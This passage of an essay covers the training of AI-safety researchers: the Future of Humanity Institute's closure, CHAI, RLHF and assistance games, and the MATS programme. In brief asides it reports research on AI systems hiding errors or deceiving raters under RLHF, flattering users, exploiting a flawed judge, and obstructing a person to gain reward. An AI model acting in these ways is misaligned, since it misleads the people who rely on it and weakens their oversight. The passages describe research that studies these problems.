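FHI had tried to free its researchers from this pressure, but that made it harder for its host to see the value of their work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophy faculty's "currency" was much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was ideas that could improve the world. The difference widened as FHI grew more prominent and began receiving funding with fewer conditions.

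FHI had also outgrown the faculty. At its peak, just before the pandemic, it had around 40 staff, most of them not philosophers. Open Philanthropy's 2018 award was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Sandberg gives the amount as £13.3 million, while Open Philanthropy gives it as $13.4 million. He reports that much of it remained unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later imposed freezes.

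Even small grants took a lot of work to receive. An FHI administrator counted 308 emails to get one into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI's staff jokingly called this amount of work "the Oxford".

Several of them told Ough that relations got worse after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment. FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to urge the vice-chancellor to give it more independence, and its staff said this was badly received.

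In late 2020 the university stopped FHI from hiring staff or new research scholars, and FHI also had to stop raising money. Every former employee Ough interviewed believed the purpose was to throttle the institute.

The freeze did so much damage because FHI relied on short contracts. It generally hired people for two or three years so that it could take a chance on unusual candidates, and Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to about 30% of them. If all 40 staff had contracts of two and a half years, 16 contracts would end each year and about 11 people would leave. The real number would have been lower because some senior researchers stayed for many years, but FHI still had to keep hiring to stay the same size, and junior researchers were especially exposed to the freeze.

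#### When did the Research Scholars Programme stop?

The regular intake of scholars appears to have ended with the freeze in late 2020. The third cohort was due to start in April 2021, but neither Ough nor Sandberg records whether it did. The university sometimes allowed exceptions, so some or all of the planned eight may still have joined. Neither mentions a later intake. FHI's summer programme also stopped, and FHI told applicants in *Summer Research Fellowship* that it would not open in 2021.

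The programme also lost its director, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who resigned in August 2021 and sent a letter to Bostrom, FHI's staff and some of its allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but thought Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little, and had put his own research ahead of good relations with the university. The letter reached the philosophy faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought Cotton-Barratt had meant well but that the letter had set the institute back administratively by about a year.

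#### From freeze to closure

FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg considers the centre a great success, so the team's work could succeed outside the university. Other lead researchers and many junior ones also left. By June 2022, FHI had only as many people as it had in 2017.

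The restrictions also stopped projects that had funding. Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's pandemic forecasting, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A donor offered to pay, but part of the money was for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened because the arrangement proved too difficult for the university to accept.

In January 2023 Oxford suspended Bostrom, FHI's director, while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996 and his new apology for it. He couldn't contact his colleagues, and staff said the university would not discuss FHI's future with them because that was a matter for the director. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

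To save the institute, senior staff considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, leaving the university, or appointing a chief executive to run the institute while Bostrom directed the research. None of these plans worked. Many staff did not want to give up their connection with Oxford, and they suspected the philosophy faculty of blocking the move to physics.

In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 one researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned from a university IT worker who wanted his computer back that FHI was closing. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April.

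#### Whose fault was it?

Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. In a statement, it said it regularly reviews how it organises research and had made the decision after such a review. It recognised the institute's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. The university has not contradicted Bostrom, who said Oxford had told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision.

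The faculty did have grounds for complaint. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. These were minor offences, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, thought that being uncooperative had constantly done the institute serious harm.

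Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics. It misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages and failed to organise itself properly as it grew.

Most of the evidence comes from FHI's side. Sandberg worked there for 18 years, and Ough's magazine, *Asterisk*, receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's biggest donor. Ough did report the complaints against FHI and ask the university detailed questions, but got only the general statement. The evidence shows the restrictions' effects on FHI much more clearly than Oxford's reasons for imposing them. Both sides probably contributed to the breakdown, although only the university could stop the hiring.

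The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future, belonged to the same faculty and outlasted FHI. Ough describes it as less eccentric and closer to ordinary academic work. The faculty could therefore work with an institute broadly similar to FHI.

### Why CHAI lasted

CHAI fitted into its university much better. Russell was already an eminent member of the department, and other computer scientists respected the conferences where CHAI published. Its PhD students had entered through Berkeley's normal admissions, so they would still have had places and advisers at the university if the centre had closed.

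The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) also continued to attract new professors. Its *Our People* page lists Emma Pierson, an assistant professor at Berkeley who planned to take PhD students in autumn 2025. Pressure to publish may have narrowed CHAI's research, but it probably also helped to protect that research.

CHAI's position was secure, but in return its students had to satisfy a computer science department. FHI's scholars had more freedom, but the faculty could stop their programme by refusing to let FHI hire. Nonprofits were not necessarily more reliable. MIRI was not part of a university, and it still ended most of its ways of bringing in newcomers by about 2022. FHI started with enough money for three years but lasted almost 19, and for most of that time Oxford gave it a respectable place to study subjects that few other universities would have taken on.

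## Did the training stay useful once language models arrived?

People who trained before 2022 had learned how to do research and had studied particular problems, such as assistance games. Their research habits stayed more useful than their knowledge of those problems. Companies came to align language models with a different method from the one CHAI's students had studied most, but many of those students switched to language models and continued doing research.

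### Ratings and hidden goals

The companies' method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An early version taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is very hard to define in code but easy to recognise. Jan Leike, by then at DeepMind, explained how it worked in the podcast interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

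1. A person watches pairs of short video clips and says which looks more like a backflip.
2. A neural network learns to predict those judgements and turns them into a score.
3. An ordinary reinforcement-learning program practises until its scores are high.

With a chatbot, people compare written answers instead of clips. Leike and Shane Legg, two of the backflip paper's six authors, had been PhD students of Marcus Hutter. Little in the method comes from Hutter's theory, AIXI, so they probably drew more on their general knowledge of reinforcement learning.

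A chatbot trained this way learns to give the answer y to a message x that maximises r̂(x, y), the predicted rating. In an assistance game, the person and the machine both try to maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, mₜ; θ)]

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, hₜ and mₜ are the actions of the person and the machine, and γ sets how much later rewards count. θ is what the person wants, which only the person knows at first.

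The difference matters when a rater makes a mistake. A program that hides its errors may get a high rating, but hiding them earns no extra reward in an assistance game, because R depends on what the person really wants. The difference also matters when a request is unclear. Suppose someone asks a coding assistant to "clean up" a file, and there is a 60% chance that they mean the layout and a 40% chance that they mean unused code. Doing the right job is worth 10, doing the wrong one is worth 0, and making the person answer a question subtracts 1. Guessing that they mean the layout is worth 6 on average, while asking first is worth 9. RLHF usually rewards one reply at a time, which discourages the assistant from asking.

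### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. The machine has to plan while unsure which goal is right, and this quickly gets much harder in larger games. It also needs a realistic model of how people behave.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, tried a much larger game. They built an assistant for the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose one for each mistake.

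A standard learning algorithm failed at this. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warned that this reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The program uses these predictions to search through possible moves, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess and Go. Working with a simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard algorithm. The builder needed 158 block moves instead of 200.

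Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant to imitate an expert helper, which resembles the stage before RLHF in chatbot training. People who played with both rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness and the imitator 1.7, while a human expert got 4.0. The players were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after someone removed one or two wrong ones.

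The experiment did not include a full RLHF assistant, partly because raters would have had trouble judging whether, say, a step to the left was more useful than a step up. It therefore doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF, the method companies use. The players also had a blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted, which people who ask a chatbot for help often don't.

For language models, the paper only sketches a method. One model would play a user with a task the assistant doesn't know, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. This should reward the assistant for asking useful questions. But the judge could make mistakes, and the assistant might learn to exploit them.

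### Was the theory bypassed?

The training stayed useful in practice. Companies built assistants that people found useful without solving an assistance game, and Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had "largely dismissed" these games for complex settings. Russell said in the Hindustan Times article *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* that until about 2020 the field tried to build machines that chose actions likely to serve their interests, and then it "started just imitating human beings".

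One defence of assistance-game theory is that it includes RLHF. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes learning from preferences as a special case of the assistance game in which people act only to give the machine information about the reward. That description is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the theory helped anyone invent RLHF. The paper also proposes an assistant that completes the obvious parts of a program and leaves the person with more choices about what to do next. This resembles Alex Turner's measure of power, applied to the user instead of the machine.

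The theory is more clearly useful if it helps researchers find faults in RLHF. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Scott Emmons, who did a PhD under Russell, helped work out how RLHF can lead to deception when an AI system sees more than the person rating it. A student of assistance games would naturally ask what each player knows. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older technique of inferring goals from behaviour, has also attracted new interest, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys its connections to language-model training.

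Russell still recommends building machines that are uncertain about their goals. In ERR's *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, he argued that chatbots flatter people because their training rewards them for pleasing users, and that a machine never completely sure of its objective could avoid this. He also pointed out that most of the excitement in AI in the mid-1980s was about expert systems, and that if researchers had given up on neural networks then, there would be no large language models now. He thinks universities exist partly so that people can work on such questions without having to ship the next product. His example shows that unfashionable research can become useful later, but it doesn't help a student predict which research will.

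### A forty-year plan

In 2020 someone asked Owen Cotton-Barratt whether the Research Scholars Programme was aimed at the next 5, 15, 40 or 100 years. He said it was mostly aimed at about 40 years, with about 15 as a significant secondary target.

In November 2026 Russell estimated that artificial general intelligence was one to four years away, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. He gave the example of an OpenAI system that had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in mathematics in a few days. If Russell is right, the technology many scholars were preparing for will arrive seven to ten years after Cotton-Barratt gave his answer, which is sooner than even his secondary target.

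Cotton-Barratt was describing when he hoped the programme would matter, not predicting when such machines would exist. Some scholars also did much shorter-term work, such as advising governments during the pandemic. But two years of exploring, perhaps followed by a PhD, is a slow way to prepare for something that may happen within a decade.

In 2024 Adam Gleave wrote in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that learning to lead research typically takes around five years. He thought a PhD looked unattractive to anyone who expected transformative AI within five years, but much better to someone who expected it in ten. A commenter objected that people who expect it "within ten years" should allow for it coming next year. Another replied that a PhD that made someone's research three times as good could still be worthwhile even if it halved the time they had to do research.

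Both can be right. Suppose for simplicity that students produce nothing useful during a five-year PhD but their research is worth three times as much afterwards.

- If transformative AI arrives in exactly ten years, the PhD gives 5 × 3 = 15 units of research, compared with 10 without it.
- If it is equally likely to arrive at any time in those ten years, the PhD gives 1.25 × 3 = 3.75 units on average, compared with 5 without it.

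In the second case, half the students run out of time before they graduate, and the other half have two and a half years left on average. In reality many PhD students do useful alignment research, which makes the PhD look better.

### Habits that carried over

Gleave is the clearest example of someone who changed problems but kept using the same skills. At CHAI he studied how to learn what people value and how to make reinforcement learning robust. According to his profile at the nonprofit FAR AI, *Adam Gleave*, he has more recently worked on detecting hidden or deceptive behaviour in the most advanced models. FAR AI also continued his PhD work on opponents that exploit apparently strong programs, with an attack on the Go program KataGo.

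Adam Gleave's PhD taught him to run research, but he co-founded FAR AI partly to do work that universities couldn't. Pour's 2023 podcast *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave (CEO, FAR AI)* describes FAR AI's purpose as supporting research that needs too many resources for academia but isn't ready to become a product.

In the comments on his post about PhDs, Gleave wrote that students learn, for example, to compare a new method with a simple existing one, repeat an experiment from several random starting points, and report how uncertain the result is. He thought AI safety researchers who had neither done a PhD nor been closely mentored skipped these steps remarkably often. The same habits apply to experiments on simulated robots and on language models.

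A critic of the post thought many PhDs teach bad habits instead, including poor methods, obscure writing and possessiveness about ideas. Gleave agreed that some research groups are like this and that students should avoid them. But he had seen plenty of people with imperfect advisers become good researchers, because they also learned from labmates, postdocs and referees. He acknowledged that universities may just have selected people who would have done well anyway.

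In 2018, Leike advised finding a supervisor who would have a lot of time for you, as Hutter had for him. He also thought researchers had to be comfortable with things they didn't understand, whereas undergraduate degrees mostly reward people for quickly learning what is already known. People who had worked on alignment when it had no settled methods had plenty of practice at working on things they didn't understand.

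### MATS: a summer with a mentor

Since 2022, many newcomers have learned alignment research through MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme. It pairs them with working researchers for about ten to twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley, with a smaller group in London. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes its first full-scale cohort, and its *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* give later numbers. A review by programme staff Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues gives figures for one winter.

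| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

MATS kept the named mentor, the cohort and the fixed term. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, write a research plan and present their results at the end. Mentors often propose the projects, so beginners don't have to find a problem alone. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly and help them when they get stuck. One research manager, Daniel Filan, did a PhD at CHAI.

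MATS dropped the degree, the thesis examination and, most importantly, the years of training that come with a PhD. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and MATS fellows get an hour every week. But that adds up to only 12 hours over twelve weeks, while Gleave's minimum adds up to about 130 hours over a five-year PhD. Fellows can apply to continue for another six to twelve months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied.

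The programme also covers agent foundations, the subject that newcomers had trouble entering in 2022. In summer 2026, Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, offered fellows a one-hour individual meeting each week and a two-hour group meeting, and aimed to settle their topics by the second week.

Many MATS mentors learned alignment through the older routes. At least five of the 23 mentors in winter 2023–24 had been CHAI interns: Turner, Stephen Casper, Erik Jenner, David Lindner and Neel Nanda. Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. CHAI took few interns in its early years, so some of its short placements had a large effect on later training.

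MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security. As with CHAI and the RSP, some of them would have done so anyway. In the winter cohort, 24% of fellows said they would probably have done alignment research alone if MATS hadn't existed, and another 13% would have done it with a different mentor. Fellows in the cohort rated their mentoring 8.1 out of 10, but thought their research taste (their judgement about which directions to pursue) had improved by only 1.35 points on a ten-point scale.

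### Still too few supervisors

Mentors' time remained scarce. Taking another fellow would have slowed 95% of the mentors that winter in their own work. MATS found a similar shortage across the field when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organisations had many promising junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them, even where they had money, so they preferred people who could work almost independently from the start.

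The best evidence for an applicant was having worked with someone the employer trusted. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers also found that three months was often too short to tell who could work independently and who did well only under close supervision. Some wanted longer trials, while others suggested four-week trials, which would do little to train people but would let employers test four or five times as many.

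Interviewees thought research taste was perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach. They expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years. Experienced engineers already get more from AI tools because they notice badly designed code. If this is right, AI is increasing the need for judgement that people usually acquire slowly, while removing some of the junior jobs where they could acquire it.

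These were impressions from a few interviews, and MATS runs training programmes that depend on donations. Some large organisations had enough supervisors but couldn't get approval for more posts. Still, people were describing much the same shortage in 2020, before most of the field's growth.

### CHAI in 2026

CHAI still trains PhD students, postdocs and interns. Its roster lists 20 PhD students, but some entries look out of date, and at least one student who mentors interns is missing. Five of those listed started in 2020 and only one in 2025. The centre may now be taking fewer students, but the roster is too unreliable to be sure.

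Postdoctoral fellows get two years of funding, which CHAI can extend to three, and may advise junior researchers and teach (*CHAI Research Fellow (PhD Students)*). Interns work with a mentor for 12 to 16 weeks. They earn $5,000 a month in Berkeley or $3,500 remotely, according to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*. MATS offers $19,200 for summer 2027, plus free housing and $24,000 worth of computing, so CHAI has to compete for people who once had few other places to go.

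CHAI profiles ten possible mentors, and their interests show that the centre has spread well beyond the assistance game. Ben Plaut studies how language models and other systems can recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help. Raj Movva looks for undesirable preferences in the data used for RLHF, and Julian Yocum studies what neural networks learn. Mark Bedaywi still works on machines that start out unsure what their users want. One intern, Dillon Sandhu, is testing how well language-model agents give up control when they would otherwise fail. This practical work is related to the off-switch problem that CHAI's students worked on in 2016.
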